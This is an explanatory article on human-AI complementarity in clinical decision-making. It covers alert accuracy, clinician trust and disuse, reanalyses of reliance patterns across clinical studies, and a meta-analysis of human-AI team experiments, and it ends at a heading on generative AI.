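# Complementarity between humans and AI in decision-making: dividing work by relative strengths, and how false alerts affect trust and use

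## What complementarity, false alerts and disuse mean

Human-AI complementarity is the idea that a person and an AI system working on the same decision can do better together than either would alone. It is relevant to courts and public offices, but the standard examples come from medicine. Hospitals already use software to read scans, check prescriptions and monitor vital signs, usually with a clinician making the final decision. Whether patients benefit depends on how accurate the software is and how clinicians respond to its output. Much of that output consists of alerts. Many are false, and a clinician who has seen enough false alerts may stop acting on true ones.

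### One scan, two readers

In a made-up example, a radiologist and an algorithm read the same 100 mammograms, and the radiologist reads 80 correctly and the algorithm 90. If their errors fall on different images, at least one of them is right about every image, and a referee who always knew which to believe would score 100. If the algorithm's 10 errors all fall on images that the radiologist also gets wrong, the referee can score only 90, the same as the algorithm alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) cites research in which people and AI models often make different kinds of errors, which gives some reason to hope for the first case. But clinics have no such referee, so the radiologist has to work out for each image, without knowing the correct answer, whether the algorithm is right and she is wrong.

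Suppose she reads the set with the algorithm's output on her screen and gets 85 right. This is augmentation, because she does better with the AI than the 80 she got without it. It is not complementarity (some researchers say "synergy"), which requires the pair to beat the better of the two alone, in this case the algorithm's 90. If accuracy were all that mattered, the hospital would have done best to let the algorithm read the set by itself. Someone who says only that AI makes doctors more accurate is claiming augmentation, not complementarity.

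Ferrario and colleagues write the condition for complementarity as

L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

where each L is the error made over the same set of cases. As they point out, this leaves a good deal out. A pair that gets 52 images of 100 right passes the test if its members score 50 and 51 alone, bad as all three figures are. A gain of one image passes just as a gain of ten does, and the extra reading time counts for nothing. An overall gain can also hide a loss for some group of patients. And because every L depends on the true diagnoses, researchers can compute it only afterwards, which is no help to the radiologist with an image in front of her. The pair's answer need not match either of the original two, incidentally. If one party overestimates the size of a tumour and the other underestimates it, the average may be closer to the truth than both.

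### Dividing work by strengths

The idea that people and machines should each do what they do best is older than AI. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that contained a list of 11 statements comparing the two. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list in full. Humans appeared to be better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines appeared to be better at responding quickly, applying strong force smoothly, doing routine repetitive tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, calculating, and doing many things at once. Taken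 literally, the list implies that we should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

One objection is that such a list goes out of date. An algorithm that reads mammograms perceives patterns, which the list counted as a human strength in 1951, and it learns to do so by generalising from examples, which is close to the inductive reasoning that the list also assigned to humans. Fitts and his co-authors anticipated this, writing about "present-day machines" and warning that nobody could foresee what machines people might build later. In 1962, Fitts called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

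Dekker and Woods (2002) raised a deeper objection to every list of this type in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that such lists treat automation as a direct substitute for a person, whereas in practice it changes the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. In the mammogram example, the radiologist's 80 out of 100 was measured when she read alone, and it may no longer hold once she can see the algorithm's marks. She may look harder at the marked areas and less hard everywhere else.

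De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory of the main pattern in automation, which is that people automate a function when the machine outperforms them at it. They also complain that the critics' alternatives don't say explicitly whether to automate a particular function. Their defence is fair if the list is meant to describe what people choose to automate. A hospital, however, needs to know how well its staff and the software will perform together, and on that question Dekker and Woods have the better argument. Some critics of the list already used the word "complementarity", but they meant that person and machine depend on each other, without the comparison of error rates that the term now implies.

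Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the choice into which functions to automate and to what extent. They started from a premise close to that of Dekker and Woods, that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. They distinguished four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. A designer can set a different level of automation for each. One program for mammograms might do much of the analysis, by marking suspicious areas and attaching a probability to them, but make no decisions. Another might recommend that the clinic recall the patient, or even send the letter unless a radiologist intervenes. Both programs are AI for breast screening, but they leave the radiologist with quite different jobs.

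Current claims about AI in the clinic divide strengths somewhat as Fitts's two columns did. They credit the machine with consistency and volume, and the clinician with context, information outside the record, and handling the rare exception. Software can apply the same criteria to the last scan of the night as to the first, and *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) says that AI can analyse large amounts of data quickly and accurately. The clinician's advantage comes partly from the limits of the record. *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?* (Nystrom, 2020) explains that automated decision support works mostly on data from the patient's electronic record, where gaps and classification errors can bias its recommendations. A nurse may know that a patient's pulse is racing because he has just walked back from the bathroom,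 which the record may not show. Wong and colleagues also note that older rule-based systems, such as those that check for drug interactions, often needed a human to adjudicate complex or unanticipated inputs.

These claims need to be tested. A clinician's extra knowledge may improve a decision, or it may give the clinician a plausible reason to dismiss a correct warning. Software that applies one standard to everybody can be consistently wrong about patients unlike those in its training data. Even a real strength helps only if the work is organized so that the strength can affect the decision. Nystrom distinguishes tools that augment a person's abilities, as a microscope does, from tools that take over part of the work and leave the person to monitor and evaluate the output. (He uses "augment" for a kind of tool, whether or not anyone has measured an improvement.) He warns that with tools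 that take over work, patient care can suffer when people are too far removed from the system or rely on it too much.

### The four outcomes of an alert

Suppose a hospital uses software to check 1,000 patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and 50 of them have it. These numbers are also made up. Each patient either has sepsis or does not, and the software either raises an alert or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

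| | Sepsis present | Sepsis absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | True alert: 40 | False alert: 95 |
| **No alert** | Miss: 10 | Correct silence: 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Both divide by a column total. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true, here 40 of 135, or about 30%, and divides by the total of the top row.

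PPV reflects what clinicians experience. They notice the 135 alerts, seven in ten of which are false, but not the 855 cases in which the system was correctly silent. PPV can be this low even when a system looks good on the other two measures. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low PPV, because the dangerous condition is usually rare among the cases the system examines (a low base rate), and that operators often respond to such warnings slowly or not at all. "False alarm rate" can mean false alerts as a share of all patients without sepsis (95 of 950, or 10%) or as a share of all alerts (95 of 135, or 70%).

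### What people do with alerts

People can depend on an alert system in two ways. Compliance is doing what an alert indicates when it sounds, as when a nurse goes to the bedside and a doctor orders the blood test. Reliance on silence is not checking for oneself while the system raises no alert. Researchers who study alarms call this "reliance", but in the wider literature that word means how far a person lets a system's output shape the decision. Compliance and reliance on silence can occur separately, since someone can comply with every alert and still make regular rounds of the other patients, or ignore half the alerts and make no rounds.

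Overriding an alert means dismissing it or going against its recommendation, rightly or wrongly. In the sepsis example, a doctor who overrode all 95 false alerts and acted on all 40 true ones would have an override rate of 70% and would have made no mistake about any alert. Alert fatigue is a decline in response to alerts, including valid ones, caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Wong and colleagues connect frequent alerts of low specificity with alert fatigue and low trust. They add that clinicians override many medication warnings and that studies have linked these overrides to higher risks of prescribing errors or adverse events. This link is a reason for concern, but a high override rate does not establish fatigue. That would take evidence that clinicians had become less responsive to valid alerts over time or as the number of alerts rose.

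In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms, still used by researchers, for how people treat automation. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. It includes what researchers now call automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong output, or miss what it missed, because they trust it. Disuse is neglect or underuse, as when a clinician ignores, silences or abandons a system that would have helped. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these alarms often occur because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate of the condition being detected. Abuse means that designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for its effect on human performance. According to Parasuraman and Riley, abuse can promote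 both misuse and disuse, so when staff on a ward ignore alarms, the cause may be a decision made by designers or managers.

Disuse means not using a system when it would have helped. Silencing an alarm that is nearly always wrong may be sensible, so a low response rate is evidence of disuse only if there is also evidence that following the system would have helped.

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, though they accept in part that misuse comes from too much trust and disuse from too little. For them, trust is an attitude, the expectation that something or someone will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which trust guides but does not fully determine, because factors such as workload and operators' confidence in their own ability also affect it. An operator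 may trust an automated aid but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it may take more effort than it saves. Conversely, a junior doctor may distrust an alert but act on it because the hospital's protocol requires it. Researchers therefore cannot infer what clinicians did from a questionnaire about trust, or what clinicians thought of the system from a record of what they did.

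Lee and See use the word calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust can be too high or too low, so increasing it doesn't always help. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

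### An alert system as a division of labour

A hospital that installs an alert system divides work between software and clinicians. The software monitors every patient continuously, which is the sort of repetitive work assigned to machines in Fitts's list. Clinicians assess the cases it flags, which requires context and judgement. In the terms of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the hospital has automated much of the acquisition and analysis of information and left the decision and the action to people. The hospital hopes the two will complement each other, with the software catching patients whom a busy ward would overlook and clinicians weeding out the false alerts.

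Whether that happens depends on how clinicians respond. Those who treat every alert as true and check nobody else reproduce the software's performance, including all 95 false alerts, while those who ignore every alert notice only what they would have noticed unaided. To do better than either, clinicians have to tell true alerts from false ones often enough, or find patients the software missed. Under this arrangement, telling alerts apart is much easier than finding missed patients, because a clinician sees every false alert and can reject it, but the 10 missed patients will be found only if somebody still checks patients without an alert.

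False alerts affect whether a human and an automated system can do better together than either does alone. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 1985 result by Sorkin and Woods that the two together may be more effective than the human alone only when the false alarm rate is relatively low. Doing better than the human alone is augmentation, which is easier to achieve than complementarity. On this result, a system with too many false alarms can fail to achieve even augmentation.

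## When a person and a machine together can beat both

A doctor often has a view of a patient before any alert sounds. If the alert conflicts with that view, she has to decide which to trust. A radiologist faces the same choice when his reading differs from an algorithm's. Much of the mathematics of complementarity concerns how often the person and the machine disagree, and how often the right answer is chosen when they do.

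### Eight patterns and two conditions

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) study yes-or-no questions with a known answer. For each decision, they record whether the clinician's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. They call the eight possible combinations reliance patterns and write each as three digits in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 101, the clinician was right, the AI was wrong, and the clinician kept her answer. In pattern 100, she was right at first but switched to the AI's wrong answer. The table shows how often each pattern occurred in two of the seven clinical studies they reanalysed.

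| Pattern | Clinician at first | AI | Final decision | Knee MRI | Ulcerative colitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 182 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 52 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 345 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 174 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 141 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 494 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 15 |
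| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 2,933 |

They then define two conditions. Human Correction holds when 101 is more common than 010, meaning that a clinician who disagrees with the AI and keeps her own view is right more often than wrong. Algorithmic Correction holds when 011 is more common than 100, meaning that a clinician who switches to the AI's view is right more often than wrong.

Suppose the final decision follows the clinician and AI whenever they agree, so that patterns 001 and 110 never occur. Campagner and colleagues prove that complementarity then holds exactly when both conditions hold. The final decision is right where the AI was wrong only in pattern 101, and wrong where the AI was right only in pattern 010, so the team's lead over the AI is the number of 101s minus the number of 010s. Similarly, its lead over the clinician is the number of 011s minus the number of 100s.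 Complementarity requires both leads to be positive, which is equivalent to the two conditions. If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, Human Correction is enough by itself, because a team that beats the AI must also beat the clinician.

The proof makes no assumption about how either party reaches an answer. This makes the theorem general, but also little more than a tally of outcomes. It identifies the disagreements that decide the result but doesn't explain why clinicians settle them well or badly.

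### The knee scans

In the knee study, radiologists judged MRI scans, saw advice from a simulated AI system, and then gave a final answer. Across 1,548 decisions, the radiologists were right 1,181 times (76%) before seeing the advice and 1,196 times (77%) after, while the AI was right 1,242 times (80%). The radiologists' final answers were right 15 more times than their first judgements, which is augmentation, but 46 fewer times than the AI alone.

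The radiologists and the AI disagreed in 507 cases. The radiologists kept their own view in 440 of these and were right in 202 (46%), so Human Correction failed. They switched to the AI's view in the other 67 and were right in 46, so Algorithmic Correction held. In the 440 cases where they overrode the AI, the radiologists made 36 fewer correct decisions than it did (202 against 238). The remaining 10 decisions in their shortfall came from cases where they had first agreed with the AI, because they abandoned a correct shared answer 11 times and an incorrect one only once.

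The radiologist, the AI or both were right in 1,465 cases. If the radiologists had settled every disagreement correctly and otherwise followed the shared answer, their accuracy would have been about 95%. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) distinguish the potential for complementarity from the effect a team realises. Here the potential was 223 more correct decisions than the AI made alone, but the team realised none of that gain.

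The radiologists had only a slight ability to tell good advice from bad. They kept their view 91% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 84% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. If they had accepted the AI's advice in half of the 238 cases where they wrongly kept their own view, the team would have reached 85% accuracy and beaten both the radiologists alone and the AI alone.

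### Seven clinical datasets

In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians judged videos of the bowel, again with a simulated AI. Both conditions held, and clinicians working with the AI were right in 84% of cases, compared with 83% for clinicians alone and 80% for the AI alone. When clinicians disagreed with the AI, they were right 59% of the time if they kept their own view and 55% if they adopted the AI's.

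The theorem in its simple form doesn't quite cover this study, because clinicians changed their answer 67 times even though the AI had given the same one. Campagner and colleagues have a second theorem for such cases, which shows that complementarity still follows from the two conditions if these changes are right at least as often as they are wrong. Here 52 were right. Together, the 67 changes accounted for 37 of the 70 extra correct decisions the team made compared with clinicians alone, more than half of a small gain. Clinicians also rejected the AI's correct advice in 345 of 519 disagreements, which shows that a team can achieve complementarity while rejecting most of the AI's correct advice.

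The next table covers all seven studies. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, show how often clinicians who disagreed with the AI kept their view when they were right and when they were wrong. If clinicians are good at deciding whose view to follow, the first figure will be high and the second low.

| Study | AI system | Clinician alone | AI alone | Team | Kept a right view | Kept a wrong view |
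|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |
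| Spinal X-rays | real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |

Complementarity appeared only in the last three studies, the only ones in which the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven studies, but Human Correction failed in the first four. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". They argue that a strong AI can prevent complementarity because clinicians come to rely on it too much and stop catching its errors.

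The counts fit that explanation poorly. In the four studies that failed, clinicians kept their own view in between 68% and 87% of disagreements, compared with only 47% in the colorectal study, which succeeded. The clinicians in the failed studies lost most by keeping wrong answers, and there is little sign that they gave up right ones.

A more accurate AI also makes Human Correction harder to satisfy even if nobody's behaviour changes, because the AI is right in more disagreements. The clinicians who looked for inflammatory lesions separated good advice from bad better than the colitis clinicians did, yet they narrowly failed the condition, with 336 cases of pattern 101 against 350 of pattern 010. Their AI was right in 57% of disagreements, compared with 45% in the colitis study. The dominance trap may exist, but researchers could show it only by giving comparable clinicians AI systems of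 different accuracy on the same cases and seeing whether the more accurate system made them less vigilant.

Campagner and colleagues say that their analysis is not a controlled test. The studies differ in task, staff and software, and five of the seven used simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a real product. The largest gain, on the spinal X-rays, came from seven orthopaedists and only 12 images. Some totals in the table also don't match the number of readers and images. Twelve radiologists reading 120 knee scans would make 1,440 decisions, but the table lists 1,548. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 images would make 84, but the table lists 288.

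### Errors that overlap

Before arbitration can help, at least one party has to be right. How often that happens depends on each party's accuracy and on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if an error by one says nothing about an error by the other and 1 if they always err together. If e_H and e_A are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation, then

P(both wrong) = e_H e_A + ρ √[e_H(1 − e_H) e_A(1 − e_A)]

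If two readers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 4% of cases, so always choosing the correct answer when they disagree would give 96% accuracy. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the maximum accuracy falls to 88%. With a correlation of 1, it falls to 80%, the same as either reader alone.

A low correlation between human and AI errors does not guarantee that a team will beat both its members. By this formula, the correlation was about 0.04 in the knee study and about 0.36 in the colorectal study. The knee team had the higher potential performance but still did worse than its AI alone. The colorectal team beat both its members because the endoscopists deferred to the AI far more often when they were wrong than when they were right.

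Hemmer and colleagues trace the differences between human and AI errors to two sources. One is information, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient but the AI has only the scan. The other is capability, since a person and an AI can process the same scan differently. AI models can pick up very small variations in data, for instance, while people can learn a task from a few examples.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how much the judgments of people and image-recognition models overlap. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and ran five models on the same pictures. The people never saw the models' answers. A statistical procedure combined the answers afterwards, using each one's confidence. The confidence scores underlying the answers had a correlation of about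 0.4 between a person and a model, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two models. As a result, adding a model to a person could help more than adding a second person, even when the model was the less accurate of the two.

The gain appeared only when the person and the machine were fairly close in accuracy, and the model predicts that some such limit would remain even if the correlation were zero. Steyvers and colleagues used a stricter test than usual, since their mixed pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. They also assumed normally distributed scores and had a computer combine the answers. Their result therefore shows how much information the two sets of answers contain, and a clinician who reads advice on a screen may extract much less.

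Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to calculate how correlated a person's and a machine's errors can be before combining their answers stops helping. They assume that each party's answer and confidence come from a normally distributed signal, and they consider any rule that combines only those answers and confidences. The model excludes discussion that produces a new answer. They claim that, in this model, no rule can beat the better party once the error correlation exceeds a threshold. When both parties are equally accurate and only slightly better than chance, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy.

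There is reason to doubt the exact cut-off of 0.8. Guo and colleagues apply the approximation to readers who are right 75% or 80% of the time, well outside the range for which they derived it. For two equally accurate parties, their formula reduces to a²/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy this gives 3.2, and since no correlation can exceed 1, the formula sets no limit there. Their proof sketch shows that confidence becomes uninformative as the correlation approaches 1, but not that there is a cut-off at 0.8. Their data do support the general claim that a high correlation limits the gain. Among 4,000 human-AI pairs drawn from the photograph experiment, those below the calculated threshold gained 4.2% on average, while those above it gained 0.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

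Two other papers suggest that useful differences between people and AI are hard to find. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the correlation between human and AI errors and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make a model err differently from people had limited effect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines a person who treats the AI's advice as new evidence when it partly repeats what she already knows. In that model, complementarity is possible only if the AI becomes good enough to help her before it becomes good enough to replace her. Greater overlap in their information narrows this range of AI ability, and enough overlap eliminates it.

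### What a combining rule cannot do

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) show in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that, within their model, a hospital cannot avoid the problem of arbitration by fixing in advance how much weight the clinician and the algorithm each get. They divide cases into types and assume that the team's average error on each type lies between the clinician's and the algorithm's. The weight on the clinician measures how close the team's error is to the clinician's. If that weight is the same for every type, the team's overall error also lies between the clinician's and the algorithm's, so the team cannot beat the better party.

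In one example from Donahue and colleagues, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. On half the records, the doctor is off by 1.15 and the algorithm by 0.2. On the other half, the doctor is off by 0.35 and the algorithm by 0.8. If the team gives the doctor's grade a weight of 0.25 on the first type of record and 0.75 on the second, its error is about 0.44 on the first and 0.46 on the second. Its average error is then 0.45, lower than that of the doctor or the algorithm alone. Donahue and colleagues then keep the same weights but make the errors differ less between the two types, with the doctor off by 1 and 0.5 and the algorithm by 0.35 and 0.65. The team's average error rises to 0.53, worse than the algorithm's, although the doctor's and algorithm's own averages are unchanged.

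In general, to beat both the doctor and the algorithm, the team has to give the doctor more weight where the algorithm does unusually badly compared with her, and by enough to make up for her larger average error. Complementarity is therefore impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type of case. In this model, a team that achieves complementarity also cannot improve on the doctor for every type of case. In the successful example, the error on the second type rose from 0.35 when the doctor worked alone to 0.46 when she worked with the algorithm, which would be a serious fairness problem if those records came mainly from one group of patients.

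These results may not hold when the person and the machine err in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of two tumour estimates. Their errors can then cancel, so the team's error on that type of case can be smaller than either party's.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) identifies a different kind of limit. It assumes that both parties give calibrated probabilities, so that when a party gives scans a 90% chance of cancer, 90% of those scans do show cancer. It considers every fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. Any such rule that never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the cases, must in effect always follow the same party, except when the other party is certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

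The sensible rule of following whichever party is more confident can produce more errors than either party makes alone, even when both are calibrated. Suppose a radiologist and an algorithm each estimate the chance of cancer on 175 scans. Both estimate 90% on 135 scans that show cancer and 40% on another 10 that also show cancer. The remaining 30 scans are healthy. On 15 of them the radiologist estimates 90% and the algorithm 40%, and on the other 15 the estimates are reversed. Both parties are calibrated, since 135 of the 150 scans each rates at 90% show cancer, as do 10 of the 25 each rates at 40%. With 50% as the cutoff for diagnosing cancer, each makes 25 errors alone. Following the more confident party produces 40 errors, on the 30 healthy scans and the 10 cancers that both rate at 40%. Averaging the probabilities produces the same 40 errors.

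Someone who had studied past cases would notice that these two disagree only about healthy scans, and she would cut the errors to 10 by answering "no cancer" whenever they disagree. Learning from records of both parties' predictions and the true outcomes is one of the ways around the theorem that Peng and colleagues identify. Another is to use predictions known to be independent, but nobody can guarantee that for a clinician and an algorithm. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible set of cases, but a particular rule may still work well in a particular clinic.

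Whether a team counts as better also depends on the benchmark. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, compares the team with the better of the two answers on every case, which for the knee scans would mean beating 1,465 correct decisions instead of 1,242. No rule that picks one of the two answers can beat this benchmark. A team can still beat it when estimating a quantity, because errors can cancel. Ferrario suggests that this benchmark may suit high-stakes decisions, but a team can fall short of it and still be a hospital's best option.

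### Designing for disagreement

A more accurate model does not necessarily make a more accurate team. In the endoscopy studies, a team using an AI that was right 83% of the time scored 78%, while a team using one that was right 73% of the time scored 80%. The tasks were different, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the knee data show how this can happen. Of the AI's 306 errors, 223 were on cases that the radiologists had judged correctly at first. Fixing only those errors would leave the team's ceiling at 95%.

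But such a version would score 95% by itself. Complementarity would then be impossible, though patients would still be better off. Independent errors and good arbitration matter most when no model that good is available, or when a clinician will make the final decision anyway.

Seeing an AI's advice can also make a person's judgment less independent, which limits how much the two can gain by working together. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a clinician is also right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is. After she starts seeing its advice, she is right in 90% of the cases where the AI is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. Her overall accuracy is still 80%, but the share of cases where at least one of them is right, which is the highest accuracy the pair could reach, has dropped from 96% to 88%. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) recommends measuring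 human accuracy separately for these two groups of cases, since the overall figure can hide the change.

Campagner and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Clinicians did this in all seven of their studies and four still failed, so the precaution may protect a clinician's independent view, but clinicians don't learn from it when to give that view up. To help with that, the researchers propose training with examples of the AI's mistakes, and software that shows how reliable it is on the case at hand or withholds advice when it is likely to be wrong. Their reanalysis did not test these measures. There is some evidence for asking people how sure they are. In the photograph experiment, this improved the combined answers about as much as correcting for each party's typical mistakes, although a computer, rather than a person, used the ratings.

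The result of Peng and colleagues suggests that a hospital needs the clinician's first judgement, the AI's output and the eventual diagnosis for the same patients before it can find out whose judgement to prefer in which cases, or train a deferral rule that assigns cases to one or the other. If it records only the final decision, it cannot tell a clinician who corrected the AI from one who agreed with it.

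## Experiments in which people decide with AI advice

In most experiments on human-AI decisions, a person looks at a case, sees an AI's advice and makes the final decision. Researchers then compare these decisions with those of people working alone and, less often, with the AI's own answers. On average, the advice makes people more accurate, but not as accurate as the better of the person and the AI would have been alone.

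### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers described 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons because many had several conditions or outcomes.

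To put results from different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07), so they showed augmentation but not complementarity. The table breaks the results down.

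| Experiments | Comparisons | Team against the better party | Team against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| AI more accurate alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Person more accurate alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| AI's explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| No explanation shown | 228 | −0.21 | 0.65 |
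| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | 0.59 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | 0.66 |

Results differed most according to whether the person or the AI was more accurate. Teams did better than either member alone when the person was more accurate (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). People in the second group improved more than anyone else with the advice, by 0.74, but remained well below the AI's accuracy.

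When the person is stronger than the AI, the last two columns show the same comparison, so 0.46 and 0.40 should be equal. The gap appears to come from fitting both groups in one statistical model. When Vaccaro and colleagues fitted the groups separately, both figures were 0.39, so the true gain is probably a little below the headline number.

Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference, although researchers had given both much attention. Results were significantly better on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, than on decision tasks, but the gain of 0.19 on creation tasks could be due to chance.

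### Hotel reviews and birds

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong shows the difference between a strong and a weak human partner. People from the same pool used the same interface to spot fake hotel reviews or classify pictures of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time on each task.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

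Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. The hotel review results are consistent with this, since people could have reached 69% accuracy there without any ability to tell good advice from bad. Someone who is right 55% of the time and adopts the AI's answer in a random 78% of disagreements would average 69%.

On the bird pictures, people improved from 81% to 90% accuracy by accepting the AI's advice mainly when they were wrong and rejecting it mainly when they were right. Switching to its answers at random would have lowered their accuracy, because the AI was less accurate than they were. If human and AI errors had been independent, at least one of the two would have been right on about 95% of the pictures, so the team came close to the most it could achieve.

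A person who can recognise birds can check a suggested answer against the picture. Readers who score 55% on hotel reviews, when guessing would give 50%, have almost nothing to check the advice against. This explanation is still a hypothesis, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. The two tasks differ in other ways, and the AI's lead on the reviews also made the AI harder to beat.

### How much the average can tell a hospital

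Results varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues calculated an I² of 97.7%, which is the share of variation between results that sampling error does not explain. The human-AI team was more accurate than the better of the two alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks. A hospital therefore can't use the average effect of −0.23 to predict how well its own staff and software will work together.

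The average is also weak evidence about other ways of organising the work, because in more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate sub-tasks in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but with only four comparisons the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

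Two statistical tests suggested that journals had favoured studies in which people did better with AI than alone, so the augmentation estimate of 0.64 may be too high. The same tests showed no sign of publication bias in the complementarity estimate, which compares people and AI together with the better of the two working alone. That estimate also stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when the researchers left out any single comparison, experiment or paper.

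Most of the experiments scored performance on a single measure. In radiology, a rare missed tumour may matter more than several false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person who prevents a few very serious errors could be worth including even if average accuracy falls.

### Explanations without feedback

The participants in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. The median number of trials was 30, and only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback.

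Compared with the better of the human or AI alone, people working with AI had an average effect of −0.17 in studies without feedback and 0.12 in studies with it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69, so it is suggestive at best. The difference was larger where participants saw explanations. There, the effect was −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, although the interval for the gain included zero.

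This may be why explanations made no difference in the original analysis. An explanation gives people a reason to believe the AI, and that reason can sound just as good when the AI is wrong. People who then learn the right answer can start to notice which reasons come with wrong answers.

The evidence for this is limited, however. Only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and no study assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to receive none. Studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, though the direction of the effect held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the original characteristics one at a time. In three studies with data for every trial, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. A radiologist who learns a patient's final diagnosis months later, or never,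 is closer to the participants without feedback.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

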